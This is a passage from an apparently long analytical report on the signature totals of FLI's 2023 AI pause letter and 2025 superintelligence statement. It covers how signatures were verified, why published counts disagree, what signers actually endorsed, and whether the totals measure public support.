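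The remaining 5,000 signatures came through Ekō, and it is harder to establish how these were checked. When Ekō changed its name from SumOfUs, it described itself as a community of 20 million people working in seven languages, and signing online petitions is one of the main things its members do. The clearest account of its methods is SumOfUs' *Privacy Policy*, last updated on 21 May 2018, more than seven years before the superintelligence statement. Ekō may well have changed its practice since.

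Under that policy, SumOfUs used people's details to "verify that you appear to be a valid petition signatory". The word "appear" sets a low standard, and the policy does not mention a confirmation email. It does describe links in the group's emails to members that could contain a code identifying the recipient, which made signing quicker. These links could partly replace a confirmation email, because signing through one showed that the member had access to the inbox, unless someone had forwarded the email. They provided no such check on visitors who found the petition another way.

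SumOfUs also published only a signer's first name and surname initial on its website, though it might give a fuller list to the petition's target, the press or the public, partly so that the signatures would be "verifiable". If Ekō still does this, a false signature in Sam Altman's name would appear as "Sam A.", and one in John Wick's name as "John W." Impersonating someone on such a list would achieve little, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

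The 2018 policy supports plex's guess that Ekō's route offered more privacy. It also gives some support to the idea that Ekō checked less, since it mentions no confirmation step and FLI requires one, but a policy about personal data need not list every check an organisation runs. Another forum user replied to plex and suggested offering one version of the petition to people who wanted their names to be public, so supporters saw privacy as a reason to choose between the two.

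Two separate forms also make duplicates harder to find. Someone might sign on FLI's site on the first day and again through an Ekō email a week later. FLI and Ekō could catch this only by comparing their signers' addresses, and under the 2018 policy SumOfUs shared personal details with partner organisations only if the signer had consented. FLI may therefore have received only a number from Ekō, without a list of people, in which case it could not have checked those signatures for duplicates. At most 5,000 signatures could be affected, about 7 per cent of the 71,390 on display.

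## How the published totals were reached and why they disagree

The superintelligence statement's own site lists 71,390 signatures, but FLI announced more than 120,000 in December 2025, and its main website lists 134,015. The pause letter's totals also disagree, but by less. FLI rarely dates its totals, so it helps to first put the figures in order and name who gave each one.

### The pause letter, 2023 to 2026

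The earliest figure comes from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, whose *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reported that over 1,100 people had signed "as of Tuesday night", 28 March. The embargo ended at about midnight that night, so hardly any of them can have learned of the letter from the news. They were mostly people FLI had invited and people who had found the leaked link, including the pranksters. Kahn still reported just over 1,100 the next morning.

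By Friday the count had risen to 1,800. It had grown by only about 700 names in three days of worldwide coverage because FLI had stopped displaying new ones while its staff caught up on checking them. The published total that week therefore reflects how fast FLI could check names and gives little idea of how many people were signing, as the larger figures in FLI's FAQs suggest.

| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
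|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023, night | over 1,100 | Daily Nous |
| 29 March 2023, morning | over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023, perhaps updated later | over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors | Future of Life Institute, FAQs |
| 22 March 2024 | more than 30,000 | Aguirre |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Future of Life Institute, the letter's page |
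| 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, the letter's page |

The last two rows are odd because they come from the same page, but the later number is 1,895 lower. The February number comes from a copy of the page that a third party saved, and the August number comes from a copy of FLI's page itself.

It is very unlikely that FLI deleted 1,895 signatures from the pause letter between February and August 2026, because it was already showing the August total of 31,810 before the superintelligence statement came out. That total appears in a copy of *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's index of letters, stored on 30 May 2026. The copy's contents are much older than its storage date. It does not list the superintelligence statement, its newest letter is from February 2024, and it gives the number of newsletter subscribers as "40,000+", when FLI already had more than 60,000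 in October 2025. A third party found 33,705 signatures in February 2026, so deletions would have had to bring the total back to exactly the number FLI had shown at least ten months before August.

A better explanation, though still conjecture, is that 31,810 is an old count stored in the page. Many websites store a number in the text of a page and use a script to replace it with the current one when someone opens the page. A program that copies the page without running the script gets the stored number. The program that made the February copy probably ran the page's scripts, because the copy contains images from UserWay, an accessibility tool that websites add by script. If this explanation is right, 33,705 was the live count on 23 February 2026, and 31,810 was the count when FLI last saved the stored number. Aguirre's "more than 30,000" in March 2024 fits this, since 31,810 would then date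 from around that time or somewhat later.

A 2024 letter that FLI wrote with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, shows the same pattern. Its signature count is 2,672 both in the old index and on FLI's site in August 2026. Few people may have been signing it by then, so this is weaker evidence than the pause letter's return to 31,810.

Two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who interviewed signers of the pause letter wrote that over 50,000 people had quickly signed it. FLI, which had an incentive to quote a large number, claimed only "more than 30,000" a year after the letter came out. The researchers may have been counting submissions, including many that FLI had not yet checked or never published. If FLI received 50,000 submissions and published 30,000, it left out two in five. That is a large share, but not an absurd one, since the public form attracted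 pranksters and FLI also had to remove duplicates and unconfirmed addresses. The 50,000 figure could equally be a mistake. Either way, it is not a count of published signatures, and nothing from FLI supports it.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025 to August 2026

Like the letter's, the statement's first published counts mostly covered people who had signed before the public could. On release day, CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700 signers, and Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800. The outlets may have checked the list at different times, or one may have used an early copy. Nation Thailand's headline also calls all of the signers "tech leaders", although the list included clergy, actors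 and retired politicians.

FLI's post claiming more than 15,000 signatures is timestamped 6:10 pm the same day. By then the headline total had grown almost twentyfold since the first reports, because the form had opened to everybody. An article by Turning Point USA, a conservative American student organisation, gave more than 29,000 and dated the statement to "Wednesday", which suggests that the article appeared within the week. The blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* gave an exact figure of 32,214 within days of the launch.

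The Center for AI Safety's newsletter does not date its total of "over 50,000", but a total that size places it in the last days of October. The newsletter also cites "five Nobel laureates", the number in FLI's launch release, while FLI counted eight by the time it reached 65,000 signatures. Either three more laureates signed in a few days, or the Center combined a newer total with an older laureate count.

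FLI wrote the newsletter giving the total as "almost 65,000" on about 31 October, since it gave readers three weeks until a deadline on 21 November. Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, provides a rough outside check. In *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have*, users bet on the number shown at the top of the statement's site at the end of 31 October, universal time. Manifold settled the question in the range from 30,000 to 99,999.

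It passed that mark in November. A later issue of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, has an item headed "Superintelligence Statement hits 100K and counting" and puts the total at "120,000+" after just over a month. FLI must have written the issue in the first days of December, because it mentions that a contest with a 30 November deadline has closed and that fellowship applicants have a month left before 5 January.

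| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | more than 700 | CyberScoop |
| 22 October 2025 | more than 800 | Nation Thailand |
| 22 October 2025, 6:10 pm | more than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute, social media |
| Within about a week of release | more than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| Within days of release | 32,214 | thezvi |
| Late October 2025 | over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
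| About 31 October 2025 | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| 31 October 2025, midnight | between 30,000 and 99,999 | Manifold |
| Early December 2025 | more than 120,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| 17 June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main website |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, the statement's site |
| 3 August 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main website |

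Apart from the row for 26 July, the table shows signing slow down as it usually does once news coverage stops. About 7,000 people a day signed until the end of October, and about 1,600 a day in November. After that, FLI gained at most about 14,000 signatures in the six months to June. The 71,390 does not fit this pattern, at least as a total for July 2026.

### Why 134,015 and 71,390 differ

The two totals differ by 62,625 signatures, and FLI does not explain the gap on either site. The explanations in this part are therefore conjecture, but some fit the record much better than others.

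The most likely cause is again a saved number. FLI's count rose from almost 65,000 on about 31 October to above 120,000 in early December, and at November's average pace it would have passed 71,390 on about 4 November. If somebody stored the total in the site's text that week and a script has updated it on readers' screens ever since, a program that copied the site without running the script would still find 71,390 in July 2026. The 134,015 also looks like a saved number, because it was the same on 17 June and 3 August, and it is hard to believe that nobody signed in those seven weeks. If so, both numbers were once correct, and the true total in the summer of 2026 was at least 134,015, unless FLI had deleted some signatures since saving it.

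The evidence for saved numbers comes from FLI's main website, but the statement has a separate site that may have been built differently. The fit to the curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any number between 65,000 and 120,000 would have fitted it at some point in November.

FLI may instead report submissions on its main website and published names on the statement's site. In that case, it would have published 53 per cent of what it received, and unopened confirmation emails, duplicates and spam could perhaps account for the rest. But FLI described both the 65,000 of October and the 120,000 of December as "signatures" in successive issues of its newsletter, and the heading about reaching 100,000 makes sense only if it was following one count. It would have had to switch from published names to submissions between the two issues without telling its readers. The counter on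 the statement's site would also have gained only about 6,400 names in the nine months after October, compared with almost 65,000 in the first nine days.

FLI may instead have deleted a large number of signatures, perhaps after discovering that a program had been filling in the form. If the statement had more than 120,000 signatures in December and 71,390 in July, FLI would have removed at least 48,600, or about two in five. FLI deleted false names in 2023 without publishing a count, so its silence now does not rule this out. However, the old total was still on the main website a week after the lower one appeared on the statement's site, and staff who had just deleted that many signatures would probably have corrected both. This explanation would matter most if true, because FLI would have announced a badly inflated number to its subscribers and left it uncorrected.

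Double counting explains very little of the gap. FLI cannot have counted every signature twice, because 134,015 is an odd number. Going by the figures FLI displays, people who signed through both FLI and Ekō could add at most 5,000 extra signatures, and the gap is more than twelve times as large. Ekō may have sent FLI a much bigger batch later, which FLI added on one site but not the other. Ekō is large enough to have done so, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

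Of these explanations, the saved number is by far the most convincing, because it requires only a common feature of web pages that FLI's main website very probably has. FLI could settle the matter by printing a date beside each total.

The dates on FLI's website also don't help settle when a total was saved. The boxes that link to the statement from FLI's other letters give the wrong date, 22 September 2025. The day of the month is right, so a mistyped month is more likely than a reference to an earlier private stage. The launch release is also dated five months late. FLI's index has similar errors for older letters. FLI dates a letter by economists to June 2015 and says it was inspired by an earlier open letter on AI, but dates that earlier letter, probably the one on research priorities, to October 2015.

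Anyone who calculated the average rate of signing from the September date would get a figure about 40 per cent too low. The 120,000 signatures reached by early December took about six weeks to collect, but counting from 22 September gives about ten.

### Ekō's 5,000

The line "Including 5,000 from the same petition by Ekō" appears directly under the total on the statement's site. The 71,390 total therefore already contains these signatures, and the other 66,390 came through FLI's own form. "The same petition" presumably means that Ekō's members signed the same sentence, with no added demands.

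Ekō's signatures have been in the total almost from the start. On release day plex guessed that FLI added them, and the rules of the Manifold question, which closed at the end of October, define the total as the number at the top of the page "including the Eko petition". So the October totals in the table that people read off the site probably include some Ekō signatures, although nobody recorded how many there were then.

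FLI does not mention people who signed both versions. If it had compared Ekō's list of names with its own and removed the duplicates, the remainder would almost certainly not have been exactly 5,000. The round number looks more like a figure that Ekō reported and an FLI staff member entered. If so, anyone who signed both versions is probably counted twice. FLI may instead have compared the lists and rounded the result, but it gives the total on its site to the last digit and so has little reason to round one part of it.

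Double counting has little effect on the total. If one in ten of Ekō's signers had also used FLI's form, the total would be 500 too high, or 0.7 per cent. Even if all of them had, 66,390 different people would still have signed, assuming that FLI's own filters caught the duplicates on its form.

If 71,390 is a saved number from early November 2025, the line about Ekō may be just as old. Ekō could have collected many more signatures since then, so its share of the 134,015 is unknown. The 5,000 should therefore be quoted only with the 71,390 and not subtracted from the 134,015.

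### Which figures to quote

For the pause letter, the best wording is "more than 30,000 signatures, by FLI's count". It agrees with every total FLI has given since March 2024, and it is true whether the live counter now stands at 31,810 or somewhat above 33,705. The best exact figure is 33,705, with a note that FLI's page showed it on 23 February 2026. The 31,810 figure has a later date but is probably an old count. For an article about the launch, the best figure is "over 1,100", given with its date, because the letter had those signatures before the public had heard of it.

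The statement's total is harder to quote because the safest figure is probably not the most accurate. "More than 70,000 signatures, by FLI's count, including 5,000 collected by Ekō" is true under every explanation above except an unlikely one in which more than a quarter of Ekō's signers also signed with FLI. It is the right wording for a writer who wants a minimum and has no space to explain, but the real total is probably nearly twice that. A writer with room for a second sentence could add that FLI claimed more than 120,000 in December 2025. That figure is better than 134,015 because FLI stated it in a sentence, in a newsletter that can be dated, while 134,015 appears undated in a box beside a wrong release date.

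The totals for both texts are best described as counts of "signatures". Aguirre wrote that "more than 30,000 individuals" had signed the pause letter, which assumes that FLI's filters had removed every duplicate and invented name. The word "verified" is also best avoided, because FLI uses it only for signatures that have passed its extra checks and has not published a total for those.

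## What signers agreed to when they signed

Even if FLI had checked every name and counted each one once, its totals would show how many people signed but not how much of the text each accepted. The sign-up form has no box for partial agreement. A signer who dislikes most of the text counts the same as one who supports every word, and a sympathiser who does not sign because of one clause is not counted.

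### The two texts side by side

| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Seven paragraphs | One sentence of thirty words |
| Main demand | Labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| Start | Immediately | No date |
| End | After at least six months | After broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
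| Other requests | A government moratorium if the labs refuse, shared safety protocols and seven policy measures | None |

The seven measures range from watermarks to public research funding, though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted only six in its FAQs. Anyone who signed the letter without reservation therefore accepted ten requests and FLI's description of the labs as locked in an "out-of-control race".

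If a sympathetic reader has a 90 per cent chance of accepting any one request, independent of her view of the others, her chance of accepting all ten requests in the letter is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The statement contains only the prohibition and its two conditions, so her chance of accepting all three is about 73 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, since people who like one AI regulation tend to like others. Still, a longer text gives a reader more reasons to refuse, or to sign with reservations.

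Precise wording also puts people off. One forum user declined to sign the pause letter because of the phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". He did not believe anyone could write safety protocols that met that standard. If the labs paused and then announced that they had written such protocols, he would want to object, and they could fairly ask why he had signed a letter saying it was possible within six months. Another user pointed out that FLI had written "at least" six months, so a signer could support an indefinite pause. The first user admitted he had misread the letter but remained uneasy about its level of trust in governments.

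Each reader decides what "strong public buy-in" means, so nobody can be proved wrong about it. The statement's wording allows both a narrow and a broad reading. thezvi, who signed the 2025 statement, read it narrowly. Its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and he argued that if they were right, no reasonable version of the policy would do much to AI development in that time. A commenter on his post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the statement's two conditions, and saw the statement as an excuse to stop AI more or less for ever.

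What a statement asks for affects who signs it, even when the statement is short. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk has 22 words and asks only that the world treat the risk as a priority. Fortune noted that its signers included many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter, and thezvi names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. The 2025 sentence is nearly as short, but it calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence, which several AI companies say they are trying to build. Tegmark did not expect their chief executives to sign it.

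### Why experts signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because a message from an MIT address was sure to reach them. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 per cent. They asked each person for a half-hour conversation, spoke to 21, and offered two online questionnaires to those without the time. The contributors lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The interviewees read and approved how the paper represents them.

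Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and several thought it was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. One anonymous signer had not read all of it.

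Others did want a pause. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be particularly wise to step back and let everybody breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher, went well beyond the letter. He did not think it was safe to develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". FLI counted Koppel and Perilli as one signature each on a letter asking labs to stop for at least six months.

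Every signer Struckman and Kupiec heard from agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, and that he had signed because on average its sentiment matched his own.

They also hoped the letter would influence somebody, though they had different people in mind. Reiner thought it would give cautious companies some cover for slowing down. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators, saying that they would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been content with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates thought the request was mistaken but signed because the famous names on the list gave it a chance of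 public impact. If many people reasoned as he did, some of the signatures reflect the influence of the invited signers.

Few of the signers who contributed shared FLI's main worry, which is threats to humanity's survival. Most talked about more immediate problems, such as misinformation, lost jobs, scams and the growing power of a few companies. Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger".

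The study shows that people can sign a text while rejecting its central demand, but not how common this was. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, it was not peer-reviewed, and they describe their sample as exceptionally small and biased. Three in four of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain themselves. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May 2023, after a month of public criticism and when a pause looked unlikely, so signers had some reason to play down how much they had hoped for one. The paper also gives few counts, so "more than a few" could mean five people or fifteen. It quotes Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president who had not signed the letter, without making clear whether he is one of the 37.

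The 37 people in the sample are also about one in 800 of the "more than 30,000" signers FLI later claimed, and Struckman and Kupiec put the total higher. They approached early signers, many of them experts whom FLI had personally invited. Members of the public, such as Maria, the nurse from Porto, had less reason than a professor to treat a signature as a tactical move, so they may have been more likely to agree fully with the letter, but the study has no evidence either way.

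### Signers who hedged in public

Some signers publicly expressed reservations about the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic at New York University, told Reuters that it was not perfect but had the right spirit. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, tweeted that he did not agree with everything in it or think a six-month pause was the best idea, but that it had some interesting things in it. Vice reported both remarks as signs that the campaign was in trouble.

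FLI wrote in its FAQs that "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent," and added that this was fine because it thought full consensus on such difficult issues impossible. That describes Marcus fairly but is too mild for Mostaque, who doubted the pause itself, the one thing named in the letter's title. FLI also warned that its FAQs did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. When the FAQs explain that the pause might apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power, they therefore give FLI's own reading, which no signer agreed to by signing.

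The total includes Mostaque but not thezvi, who thought the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign. He was glad at first that it existed, but later decided he had been wrong, because opponents had spent years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if everyone with that worry must have wanted the pause.

### Many reasons for one sentence

Struckman and Kupiec's findings may not apply to the superintelligence statement, which has different wording and drew different signers. In a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark recalled his conversations with early signers of the 2025 statement. He said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon was among those who feared that workers would end up living on handouts. Religious leaders objected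 on grounds of human dignity, and some disliked the idea of atheists in San Francisco building a new god. Tegmark had an interest in presenting the coalition as broad and was speaking from memory, but such different people probably did have different reasons for signing.

They could all have supported the same prohibition for those reasons. But some signers' comments suggest that they wanted something other than the sentence they signed. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wrote that developers and policymakers must consider the potential danger of superintelligence, which is a much weaker demand than prohibiting it. On the LessWrong copy of thezvi's post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a signer complained that the statement was too weak. He wanted to prohibit artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as a person, because its owner could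 turn it into superintelligence just by adding hardware. Nate Soares, a long-standing advocate of halting the race, would have written a different statement but signed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences.

FLI attributed further views to the signers. In the launch release, Hardin presented them as calling for "secure innovation through controllable AI tools" in health, energy and education. The context paragraph on the sign-up site praises AI tools, but the sentence people signed does not mention them. FLI's newsletter cited the mix of signers, including Bannon and Susan Rice, as a sign that both Republicans and Democrats want AI rules. FLI may well be right, but a signer could want this prohibition and oppose most other regulation of AI.

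### Ball's objection and the reply

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Within days of the launch, thezvi reported that Ball's main objection was that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". If so, the signatures would show little more than support for an appealing idea in the abstract.

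He gave his reasons in the debate with Tegmark. Governments can prohibit superintelligence only by passing a law, and the law would have to define it. Ball imagined a system that had solved the great open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences, and wrote code and legal arguments better than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could well be safe, but many plausible definitions would ban it. He also argued that researchers cannot establish whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of one. Lawmakers would therefore have to exempt some approved group, which would then hold a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments. Ball thought this could be dangerous too, and he doubted that countries would cooperate to enforce the ban.

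The conditions for lifting the ban troubled Ball more than the ban itself. He told the blogger Scott Alexander that he would have kept quiet if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because he could not see how research would proceed under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

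Alexander replied that people may state a goal before they have a plan, and can work out the details once everyone knows how many others share the goal. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. That is true, but it concerns whether a ban would work, while Tegmark was arguing that people can sensibly ask for one before lawyers have drafted it. In the debate, Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate, calling it "a feature", and that he wanted to create the political will to bring experts together to write the law.

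Alexander and Tegmark defend the statement well, but on their account the signers left the policy open on purpose, so nobody can cite the number of signatures as support for a particular law. Tegmark himself proposed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to make a safety case before releasing a powerful system, and the law would not need to define superintelligence. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, and remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban.

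At least one signer, the podcast's host Nathan Labenz, had doubts about that regulator. He signed because he opposes a rush to superintelligence and wanted others to know how many well-informed people do. In his introduction to the debate, he said he "definitely" did not love the idea of such a regulator but might reluctantly accept it if there were nothing better. He also agreed with Ball that turning the statement into workable policy would be hard.

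Ball's prediction that people would refuse to sign something concrete does not fit the pause letter, which made a concrete demand and still collected tens of thousands of signatures. But the experts Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had mostly treated the letter as a general warning. FLI's specific wording did not stop them from signing, but signing did not mean they supported the specifics.

In a third text, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, the organisers of a different statement describe circulating it among people who had done technical research on AI safety, most of them outside the leading labs. Some agreed with the view it expressed but declined to sign because of the wording.

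## Whether the two totals can be compared as measures of support

The superintelligence statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, and the pause letter's page shows 31,810. This difference does not establish that support for restraining AI companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, because several things besides support affect how many signatures a text collects.

### What a total is made of

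A published total depends on four quantities:

*total = people who saw the text × share of them who signed × share of signatures that passed the checks + fakes and duplicates that the checks missed*

A person who gets the link from a colleague adds one to the number of people reached. Whether she fills in the form affects the share of those people who sign, and whether she opens the confirmation email affects the share of signers who confirm. If she signs again through Ekō and nobody notices, she adds one to the number of undetected duplicates.

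Support for a text affects its signature total mainly through the share of readers who sign, and that link is loose. Many people who agree with a text never sign it, and some of the experts who signed the pause letter did not want a pause. Support can also increase the number of readers, because keen signers pass the text on to others.

Suppose two organisers publish equally popular texts, so that 2 per cent of the people who see either one sign it. Two million people see the first text and 40,000 sign. Eighty per cent of those signatures pass the checks, and the organiser also counts 500 undetected fakes and duplicates, for a total of 32,500. Five million people see the second text and 100,000 sign. Ninety per cent pass, and with 1,000 undetected fakes and duplicates the total is 91,000. The second total is 2.8 times the first, although the texts are equally popular.

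A less popular text can even get more signatures. If only 1 per cent of the five million had signed the second text, its total would have been 46,000, about 40 per cent more than the first, although people who saw it would have been half as likely to sign. FLI displays the total for each of its texts but not the number of people who saw it, so outsiders cannot calculate the share who signed.

### Seven ratios

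The ratio between FLI's totals also depends on which figures a writer picks.

| Statement | Letter | Ratio | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71,390 | 31,810 | 2.2 | Both pages showed current totals in the summer of 2026 |
| 71,390 | 33,705 | 2.1 | The letter's higher count is the live one, but the statement's lower count is current |
| 66,390 | 33,705 | 2.0 | As above, and signatures collected by Ekō do not count |
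| 71,390 | 50,000 | 1.4 | The two MIT researchers were right about the letter |
| 134,015 | 31,810 | 4.2 | The main website is right about both texts |
| 134,015 | 33,705 | 4.0 | The highest figure FLI has shown for each text is the best one |
| 800 | 1,100 | 0.7 | The launch counts are comparable |

The ratio of 4.0 is probably closest to the truth, because 71,390 and 31,810 both look like old numbers saved in the pages. If so, a reader who compares the totals on the two texts' own pages gets about half the real ratio. The ratio of 1.4 is the weakest of the seven, because the 50,000 may be a count of submissions and FLI has not published a comparable count for the statement.

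The launch ratio is the only one that puts the letter ahead, and it depends on the hour at which the statement's signers are counted. Quartz and other outlets reported "more than 1,100" signers for the letter. On the statement's release day, some outlets gave 700 or 800 signers, while The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* gave more than 1,000 and The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* more than 2,000. FLI claimed 15,000 by the evening. Dividing these counts by the letter's 1,100 gives ratios from 0.6 to almost 14. The low counts mostly cover people whom FLI had approached in advance, so the 0.7 ratio compares two groups of invited signers.

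### How petitions grow

The best evidence on how signatures accumulate comes from petitions to the UK government, because researchers could record the count on every petition as it grew. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, collected hourly counts for 19,789 petitions between August 2011 and February 2013. Half had a single signature, and only 0.7 per cent reached the 10,000 needed for an official response.

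They described this growth with a short formula:

*N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))*

Here N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, and μ is how readily each signature on a particular petition brings in others. The attention that petitions still receive at that age is r(t), which is the same for all of them. If μ is 1 and r is 0.5, a petition with 1,000 signatures gains 500 in the next hour. The researchers found that r fell to 0.001 after ten hours. With r that low, a petition with 1,000 signatures would gain one.

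Yasseri and his colleagues concluded that a petition's fate is virtually set after 24 hours, but most of its signatures can still arrive later. A petition that had 100,000 signatures after three months had needed, on average, 3,000 in its first ten hours, so 97 per cent came after that. The researchers also estimated r from the average over all petitions, half of which never gained a second signature, so the steep fall in r describes a typical petition better than one with a professional campaign behind it.

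Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013) found similar evidence in an earlier study, *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, which followed 8,326 petitions on the government's previous site for two years. Petitions that gained more signatures on their first day tended to have more at the end. Growth came in a few large jumps separated by long quiet periods, and half of the petitions stopped growing within 27 days.

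Yasseri and his colleagues explain the pattern by how people hear of a petition. Signing takes so little effort that many people are always willing to do it, and the organiser's main difficulty is reaching them in time. About half of the visitors to the UK site came from Facebook or Twitter, where posts soon drop out of view. If the same is true of FLI's texts, the first quantity in the model, the number of people who saw the text, affects the total most.

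### What differed between the campaigns

Both of FLI's campaigns had worldwide publicity, but FLI organised the publicity better the second time. In 2023 somebody leaked the letter, and FLI spent the launch removing false names. In 2025 it had a settled list of famous signers, a page of ready-made posts and a newsletter with more than 60,000 subscribers. The newsletter recommended a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations on why viewers should sign. The UK research suggests that each push like this can set off a new burst of signatures, and the statement gained about 55,000 in November, well after the first news reports.

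Famous signers helped both campaigns. The letter had Elon Musk, who could attract more attention than almost anyone. The statement's signers were known for a wider range of things and had separate audiences. Kate Bush's listeners, Glenn Beck's viewers and people who follow the royal family may never have seen a letter about training runs. Some of those audiences must have been new to the subject, but the list of names doesn't show how many of their members signed.

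The second petition site matters little to the lower total, since leaving out Ekō's signatures only moves the ratio from 2.1 to 2.0.

FLI stopped displaying new signatures for a time in March 2023, which held down the letter's early counts, so comparing the two texts after three days would greatly overstate the statement's relative support. The effect on the final total is harder to judge. FLI could publish the delayed names later, but experiments that Yasseri and his colleagues cite show that people's willingness to sign depends on how many others they believe have signed, so some visitors who saw a frozen list under a notice about vetting probably left without signing.

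The letter has been open for much longer than the statement, but dividing each total by the text's age makes the comparison worse. Petitions gain most of their signatures early, so a long quiet period lowers the monthly average even if support has not fallen. By February 2026 the letter had averaged fewer than 1,000 signatures a month since its launch, and by June 2026 the statement had averaged about 17,000, nearly eighteen times as many. Comparing the texts at the same age is fairer. A year after its release the letter had "more than 30,000" signatures, while the statement passed 120,000 in six weeks.

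Targets can also affect totals. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government*, a 2019 study of the 10,950 petitions accepted in the 2015–2017 parliament, found that signing patterns changed around 10,000 signatures, when a petition gets a government response, and around 100,000, when a debate becomes possible. Signers may feel that a petition has succeeded once it reaches a threshold, or its organisers may stop campaigning. No number of signatures triggers an official response to an FLI text, so FLI's campaigners had no natural point to stop.

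Missed fakes could explain the gap only if there were a great many of them. The largest known purge on the UK site involved a petition for a second vote after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In rejecting a separate petition to check the signatures, UK Parliament's *An authenticity check on people supporting petition for 2nd EU referendum* stated that officials had removed 77,000 fraudulent ones. The Independent's *EU referendum petition* reported that more than three million remained, so officials had removed about 2.5 per cent.

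The officials could only remove the fakes they found, and FLI's checks are different, so the percentage does not apply exactly to FLI's signatures. It still shows that fakes are a far-fetched explanation for the statement's total being twice the letter's. For false names alone to account for the difference, half of the statement's signatures would have to be false, twenty times the share that officials removed from a bitterly contested petition.

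### What polls found

Public concern about AI also changed between the two campaigns, and this is the only difference between them that a measure of support should reflect. Opinion polls are much better at detecting that change, because pollsters choose whom to ask and put the same question to people who care about AI and people who don't. A petition counts only people who found it and chose to sign.

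FLI sponsored the poll that most closely matches its own texts and released it three days before the statement. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It recruited them by text message and from a survey panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer surveys, and weighted the answers to match the population.

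Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations. They also read that, in the view of many AI researchers, such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The final sentence was balanced, noting that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. But people who have just read about machines outmanoeuvring military planners may answer more cautiously than people who haven't read the description.

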